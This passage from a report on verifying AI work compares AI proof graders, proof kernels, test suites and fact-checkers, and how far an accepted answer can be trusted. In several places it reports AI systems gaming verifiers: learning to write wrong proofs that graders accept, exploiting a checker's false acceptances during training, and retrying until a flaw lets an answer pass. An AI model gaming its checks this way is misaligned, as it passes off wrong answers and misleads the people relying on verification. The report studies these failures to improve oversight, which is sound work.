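Asking the same grader again does little to correct this. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in solutions to olympiad problems and compared AI grades with those of experts, using a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between two experts was 0.76. The best AI model scored 0.53 without a reference solution, and none reached 0.70 even with a reference solution and a marking scheme. Taking the most common of 16 grades improved the results by only about 5 per cent on average, although the models ran on a setting that makes repeated answers similar.

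*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes OSVerify, a system from Stanford. A "proposer" splits a proof into parts and lists possible errors in each. A "validator" then takes one suspected error at a time and, with the whole proof in view, classifies it as imaginary, minor or substantial. OSVerify rejects the proof if the validator confirms at least one substantial error.

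The first experiment tested whether judging a named error is easier than judging a whole proof. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the same model scored 0.90 when judging named errors and 0.68 when judging whole proofs. The table gives the share of flawed solutions that each method rejected when it could reject at most 5 per cent of the valid ones.

| Problems | One grader | Vote of 16 | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
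|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam competition | 0% | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| Hard2Verify (contest problems) | 54.4% | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| First Proof (research problems) | 0% | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |

The zeros mean that a single grader could stay within the 5 per cent limit only by passing everything. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection cut-off using the test problems themselves, so all the multi-step methods would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. They also chose a fairly weak model to imitate problems too hard for the grader.

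These results are the best argument for stacking graders. Every column uses the same model, yet OSVerify finds many errors that a vote misses, even with the same amount of computing. The model can therefore recognise some errors that are apparent blind spots, once something directs its attention to them. A validator also makes it practical to flag more suspected errors, because it can discard most of the resulting false alarms.

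On Hard2Verify, training the validator gave no improvement because it was already confirming nearly every real error that the proposer had listed. In most of the flawed solutions that still passed, the proposer had found nothing substantial, and later layers can only confirm errors that have already been listed. DeepSeek's meta-verifier has the same limit.

Nie and colleagues also ran OSVerify, with stronger models, on 11 of OpenAI's mathematics preprints. In each one, it found a mistake that OpenAI's own models had missed and that experts confirmed, though the main conclusions survived correction. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, describes a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 50 years. Claude models and GPT-6 Astra found no error in twelve rounds of review, but OSVerify then found one using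 the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Liu helped develop OSVerify and write the proof. These examples also don't show how many errors OSVerify misses.

Missed errors matter more when an AI builds on its own results. Danus, another system that Liu worked on, accepted 3,157 intermediate facts while proving one theorem and used 499 of them in the final proof. If 1 per cent of those 499 were false, the proof would contain about five false steps. Liu reports that Danus is known to accept false facts occasionally, and that this was one reason for building OSVerify.

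Other systems from 2026 differ mainly in who or what decides the final labels. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a meta-verifier that compares each review with experts' annotations and penalises both missed and invented errors. This closes the gap in DeepSeek's design, but only for proofs that experts have annotated. *ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines agreement among several models with human audits. *QED-Nano* (2026), which presents a small proof-writing model, selects its grader mainly by comparing candidates' grades with those of a larger model, Gemini 3 Pro, which it found to match human judgement.

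### Graders and kernels

A proof kernel applies the same rules however a proof is written, but an AI grader may respond to how the proof looks. In *QEDBENCH*, two of the judges gave somewhat higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, although GPT-5.2 Pro did not. Authors can also learn, deliberately or through training, to write wrong proofs that AI graders accept. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) concludes that checking has to come from a source "the prover cannot satisfy by agreement", such as a kernel.

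A grader is also harder to correct than a kernel. When someone finds a bug in a kernel, its developers can change the rule and recheck old proofs. When Gonzalez and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 Pro a stricter marking scheme that penalised using advanced theorems without proof, its agreement with the experts hardly changed.

A kernel checks only formal proofs, however, and cannot determine whether the definitions in them are right. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes how AI agents used Lean to prove the correctness of a program that translates code into machine instructions. It notes that an agent "cannot talk its way past the kernel", but both bugs found were in a formal model that the agent had written itself. A grader that reads ordinary language could at least flag possible errors in such a model.

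*LeanPRM* (2026) uses Lean to label each step of 10,634 ordinary-language proofs and trains graders on the labels. On four of five benchmarks, these graders did better than ones trained on a well-known set of human labels. The human-labelled set contained different material, so part of the gain may come from training on proofs rather than from Lean's labels. All the wrong steps were mistakes Claude made, so the graders may be worse at spotting errors that Claude doesn't make.

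## When trust in a verifier is better founded than trust in the AI

A proof kernel and an AI grader work very differently, but both accept or reject answers, so the same arithmetic applies to them. Suppose an AI's answer is right with probability *p*, and a verifier accepts right answers with probability *s* and wrong ones with probability *f*. An accepted answer is then right with probability

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

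The earlier formula for Lean proofs is the special case in which *s* is 1. The examples below use *s* = 0.95.

| Situation | *p* | *f* | Chance that an accepted answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary problem | 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
| Ordinary problem, and the AI games the verifier | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.79 |
| Hard problem | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

The same checker is far less useful on the hard problem because many more of the answers it checks are wrong. In 1,000 attempts, about 10 answers are right and 990 are wrong. The checker accepts nearly all of the right answers, but also about 50 of the wrong ones.

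Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by *s*/*f*, the rate at which the checker accepts right answers divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. For this checker the ratio is 19, so acceptance raises odds of 7 to 3 to about 44 to 1, but raises odds of 1 to 99 to only about 1 to 5. If gaming raises *f* to 0.6, the ratio falls to about 1.6.

So an accepted answer deserves more trust than an unchecked one from the same AI whenever *s* is larger than *f*. Most verifiers meet that standard, but someone who has to act on the answer may need a much higher one. At odds of 44 to 1, using accepted answers does more good than harm on average if a wrong answer does less than 44 times as much harm as a right one does good. On the hard problem, a wrong answer would have to do less than a fifth as much harm as a right one does good. Making accepted answers to the hard problem 95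 per cent reliable would take an *f* of about 1 in 2,000. A proof kernel can plausibly achieve that against honest mistakes, but the test suites and AI judges in earlier sections fall well short.

Training an AI against a verifier can raise *f*. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of training with imperfect verifiers and conclude that a verifier's error rate matters less than whether the AI can learn to trigger its false acceptances. In one of these studies, Lv and colleagues reversed the verdicts on a random 40 per cent of questions. A Qwen model still scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent after training with correct verdicts, although a Llama model collapsed when 30 per cent of verdicts were reversed. Egashira and colleagues used a checker that wrongly accepted answers containing the keyword "python". Accuracy after training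 was 0.6 per cent with this fault and 85.6 per cent without it.

### Trying until something passes

An AI that fails a check can try again. On the hard problem, each attempt has a 5.9 per cent chance of acceptance, so the chance that at least one passes is 95 per cent in 50 attempts and 99.8 per cent in 100. But however many attempts it takes, the first answer to pass still has a 16 per cent chance of being right.

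Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, described this limit and tested it on short programming problems. They let models retry until a program passed a problem's original tests, then ran much more thorough tests on it. Even with unlimited attempts, many weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o. The researchers also calculated when to stop trying if a wrong program that passes the original tests does harm. If that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they compared. If the harm was great enough, it was best not to try at all.

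The limits are this low because problems differ in difficulty. On any one problem, the tenth attempt is as likely to be right as the first, but answers to easy problems tend to pass early, which leaves the hard ones for later attempts. Suppose half of an AI's problems are like the ordinary one in the table and half are like the hard one. Then 91 per cent of the answers that pass on the first attempt are right, but only 27 per cent of those that first pass on the fifth attempt are.

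In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found that accepted solutions to mathematics problems were wrong more often when a model had needed more attempts. Human experts judged 28 per cent of accepted solutions wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35 per cent on those that took three or four, and 49 per cent on those that took five to eight. AI judges noticed far fewer of these errors, and one put the last figure at 12.6 per cent. Anyone who relies on an accepted answer should therefore ask how many attempts it took.

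Retrying does make a right answer more likely. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the chance of ending up with a right answer is the chance that at least one attempt passes multiplied by the chance that an accepted answer is right. On the hard problem, retrying raises this chance from about 1 per cent with one attempt towards 16 per cent with many, but it also raises the chance of ending up with a wrong answer from 5 per cent towards 84 per cent. Retrying may be worthwhile for a researcher who can study the accepted answer before using it, but not for someone who will act on whatever passes.

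More attempts also make up for wrong rejections. Iyengar used an AI reviewer to filter patches for SWE-bench Verified. When the agent had only one attempt, it solved 32.5 per cent of issues without the reviewer and 25.1 per cent with it, because the reviewer discarded correct patches.

A value of *f* measured on one AI may not hold for another. Iyengar compared 17 models on HumanEval, a benchmark that Stroebl and colleagues also used. Its original tests accepted 1.5 per cent of the wrong programs from the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31 per cent of those from GPT-4o. This doesn't contradict the finding by Stroebl and colleagues that weaker models have more "false positives", by which they mean the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Suppose a weak model is right 10 per cent of the time and a strong one 90 per cent, and the tests accept every right program. At Iyengar's rates, 12 per cent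 of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3 per cent of the strong model's, even though the tests catch a smaller share of the strong model's mistakes.

Stroebl and colleagues exempted proof checkers from their argument because an accepted proof is "guaranteed to be correct". The false Collatz disproof shows that this guarantee can fail. If a kernel has a bug that an AI can find, the AI will eventually find it by retrying.

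### Adding a second checker

Suppose the answer to the hard problem must also pass a second, equally good checker. If the two checkers' mistakes are independent, *s* becomes 0.95² and *f* becomes 0.05², or 1 in 400. An answer that passes both then has a 0.78 probability of being right. If the checkers make exactly the same mistakes, the probability stays at 0.16. Partly shared errors remove most of the benefit. If the second checker accepts 60 per cent of the wrong answers that the first accepted, which is about the overlap among the leading AI judges in the previous section, the probability is only 0.23.

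Asking more judges can make matters slightly worse, because a majority vote helps only if it raises *s*/*f*. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to mathematics questions were accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of a single one increased the acceptance of right answers by 2.6 per cent and of wrong answers by 5.2 per cent. On difficult science questions, however, voting cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

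Engineers faced the same question about ordinary software decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs to the same specification, and the system uses the output that most of the programs agree on. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, working separately, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests and compared the results with those of another, heavily tested program.

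Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 per cent of the time. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests. If their mistakes had been independent, their individual failure rates would have produced about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed.

Some programmers made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give the wrong result in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, remembered only one of the two possible angles, 0 and 180 degrees. Programmers at both universities seem to have found the same parts of the problem difficult. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

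Comparing the programs would still have been worthwhile. The published counts imply that 92 per cent of the tests with any failures had only one failing program. Knight and Leveson concluded that the method may work, but less well than if failures were independent, and that other kinds of program might give different results.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions of a program again because AI has made them cheap to write. Twenty-seven programs from one AI model may well share more mistakes than programs by 27 students. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that for extremely reliable programs, no experiment can justify assuming that versions fail independently. Proof kernels also fail too rarely for anyone to measure how often two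 of them fail together. Instead, people have to check whether one kernel's design was copied from another's, as lean4lean's was, and remember that a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in both.

### The cases compared

The table compares the report's nine cases. The sizes in the second column are rough judgements of how much has to work correctly, not counts of lines of code.

| Case | Trusted base | Specification gap | Pressure to game | Can people repeat and repair a failure? | Who can inspect the verifier? | Where the chain stops |
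|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking one compiler with another | Small: second compiler, comparison program, computer | Wide: a match does not show that the source code is good | Low: a saboteur must guess the second compiler | Yes | Anyone able to compile the code | Assumption that the two compilers do not hide the same Trojan horse |
| Lean and the false Collatz disproof | Small: kernel, its compiler, computer | None: the statement was the intended one | High if developers reward any accepted proof | Yes, within a day of the report | Programmers | The kernel's code and a strong set theory |
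| OpenAI's Lean-checked theorems | Medium: Lean and each theorem's definitions | Varies: about 38 of 290 omit the main theorem | Moderate: an easier statement would also pass | Yes | Mathematicians who can read Lean | Someone's reading of the statement |
| Lean-zip | Medium: kernel, compiler, runtime, operating system | Wide: no theorem about the archive reader | Low so far | Yes | Programmers | Someone's judgement of what the theorem should cover |
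| Philipp's proved checkers | Medium: Isabelle, compilers, specifications, file-reading code | Narrow: "no solution exists" is easy to state | Moderate: AI agents wrote the code and proofs | Yes | Programmers, with a list of what to inspect | Isabelle's kernel and a human reviewer |
| SWE-bench | Medium: tests, harness, project code | Wide: tests try only a few inputs | High | Usually | Programmers | The developers' idea of a correct fix |
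| AI answers with citations | Large: search, ranking and the AI, unless the reader opens the link | Wide: a page can support a false claim | High: anyone can plant pages | Partly: search results change | Anyone can read the page, but not the ranking program | The source's own evidence |
| AI fact-checkers and Community Notes | Large: AI, search results, human raters | Wide: approval is not the same as truth | High if developers train the AI on ratings | Partly | Anyone can read the cited sources, but not the AI's workings | Human labels and ratings |
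| AI models that grade proofs | Large: the whole model | Moderate: nobody has stated exactly what a good proof is | High if the grade is the AI's reward | Partly | Experts can check the faults it names, but not easily those it misses | Experts' grades |

A small trusted base does not help with questions outside the specification, as lean-zip's archive reader showed. The pressure to game a verifier depends on how people use it, so the entries in that column can change even if the verifier does not.

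### When the verifier's chain is sturdier

A verifier improves on trusting an AI directly if it keeps the AI out of the trusted base, which it does when its verdict depends on the evidence and not on who supplied it. Philipp's project only partly meets this condition, because AI agents also wrote the checkers, and users still have to trust the agents for the unproved code around the checkers. A verifier can therefore remove the need to trust an AI's answers but still leave users trusting code the AI wrote.

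Someone who knows what people wanted must also be able to understand the specification. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) shows how difficult this can be. In the study, 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions, which are short conditions that a function's result should satisfy. They judged correct assertions accurately 74 per cent of the time but incorrect ones only 49 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations did not help overall, and poor ones made the programmers more confident than no explanation did.

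In one example from the paper, a function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given distance. The AI's assertion looks reasonable, but a function that always answered "no" would satisfy it. Trying the assertion on a few deliberately wrong results would expose this. Reading a specification may also be easier for someone like Taylor, who was checking formal versions of Taylor's own theorems. So even if a specification is short and public, someone needs to have tested it or compared it with an independent account of what it should require.

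Trust in a verifier is also better founded if people can reproduce a failure and repair it for everyone. Lean's developers did this with the Collatz bug, but only once someone had found it, probably years after it was introduced. AI judges are harder to repair. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Li and colleagues, who retrained a judge that accepted meaningless symbols and phrases. This cut its false acceptances in a training run from 655 to 42 on average, but a new search found other meaningless strings that the retrained judges accepted 9 to 31 per cent of the time.

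Finally, *f* has to stay low when an AI searches for ways to pass. Keeping part of the verifier secret helps, but outsiders cannot inspect or repair a secret verifier. SWE-bench hid its tests from the AI but made them public for human readers, and models have since learned some of the original fixes in training. Lean's kernel is instead open for anyone to attack, which works if honest researchers tend to find bugs first and users install the repairs quickly. For test suites, which always miss some inputs, it is safer to use new hidden tests and publish them afterwards.

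### When the chain only looks shorter

A check adds little if the AI that gave the answer also does the checking. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on chatbots and fact-checking, some participants checked a chatbot's answer by asking the same chatbot, so they were still trusting one system. DeepSeek's proof-writing model is a difficult case for this rule because it graded its own contest proofs, and its approval was a good guide to what human experts thought. But people learned that from the experts' grades. On a new kind of problem, where no expert has compared the model's approval with the truth, that approval would be much weaker evidence.

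A chain also looks shorter than it is if the verifier checked a narrower claim than the one people believe, as with OpenAI's Lean code for the paper on Lech's conjecture. But a narrow claim may be enough for some people, as lean-zip's theorem may be for someone who only decompresses files that lean-zip compressed. How well a proof justifies trust can therefore depend on what a person needs it for.

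Verification sometimes depends on a step that nobody carries out. AI answers with links look verifiable, but opening the linked page is usually the whole check, and people seldom do it. A Lean proof of 13 million lines avoids this problem because a program has already checked the steps, and people need to read only the statement and its definitions.

### What a "verified" label does to its readers

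A checker's label can do harm if it replaces a check that people would otherwise make. Suppose 300 of an AI's 1,000 answers are wrong, and a careful reader working unaided spots 60 per cent of those and misses 120. A checker that passes 5 per cent of wrong answers (*f* = 0.05) would let through only 15, so the reader would do better to rely on it completely. But if the AI has learned to game the checker and *f* is 0.6, the checker passes 180, and a reader who trusts the label accepts more wrong answers than one working unaided. If the reader keeps checking, and the mistakes the checker misses are no harder for the reader to spot than the rest, only 72 get through.

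Many people do relax their checking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated results and discount evidence against them. It cites an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when this took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result from this bias, following wrong advice and overlooking a problem because the tool did not flag it. A false "verified" label makes the second kind more likely, and it is hard to notice because nothing appears to need attention.

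In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), a small study of people checking articles based on data, the automatic checker recognised misleading claims in only 12 of 29 cases and marked most of the others "verified". Participants who could use the checker did little better, with 15 of 29. Most of the mistakes involved one claim, that audiences universally prefer serious stories, which was based on the true statistic that dramas have the highest average rating on the film site IMDb. A tool or person who checked only the statistic would have approved a bad inference.

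*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) tested people at the US Military Academy and members of the public, and found that both groups rejected an AI's correct advice more often than they followed its wrong advice. The experiment did not measure how often people overlook problems that a tool fails to flag, so it is only weak evidence about "verified" labels. It is still a reason not to assume that every reader will believe such a label, and readers who don't believe it gain little from even a good verifier.

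How well people judge claims also depends on what a fact-checker shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge sentences written by Google's Gemini, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about. People who saw its reasoning and verdict did much better than people without help when it was right, but worse when it was wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations from sources avoided this harm. Accuracy rose from 71 to 79 per cent on the sentences that the fact-checker had judged correctly, and did not change significantly on the rest.

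This fits with earlier research, summarised in *Trusting the Tool*, which found that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking an answer is much easier than working it out. A short quotation from a source can make checking easier, as a certificate does. But after participants had more practice, quotations no longer helped them, and the fact-checker's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were without it.

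Jain and colleagues got the best results by accepting the AI's verdict where it was confident and having people judge the remaining sentences with the help of its sources. This combination was right 91.3 per cent of the time, compared with 87.7 per cent for the AI alone. The method depended on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its accuracy, which the AI's developers had checked against reliable human labels.

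A label can also stay in use after the checking behind it has become less reliable. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes a university course in which students used AI-written study materials that a person had verified. The students trusted the label because they knew the verifier from tutorials. The paper warns that checking could become cursory as AI material increases, or that a new version of the AI could make different mistakes, while the label stays the same. It recommends recording who checked what and when. For a Lean proof or a test suite, the record could also include the exact statement, the version of the checker and the number of failed attempts.
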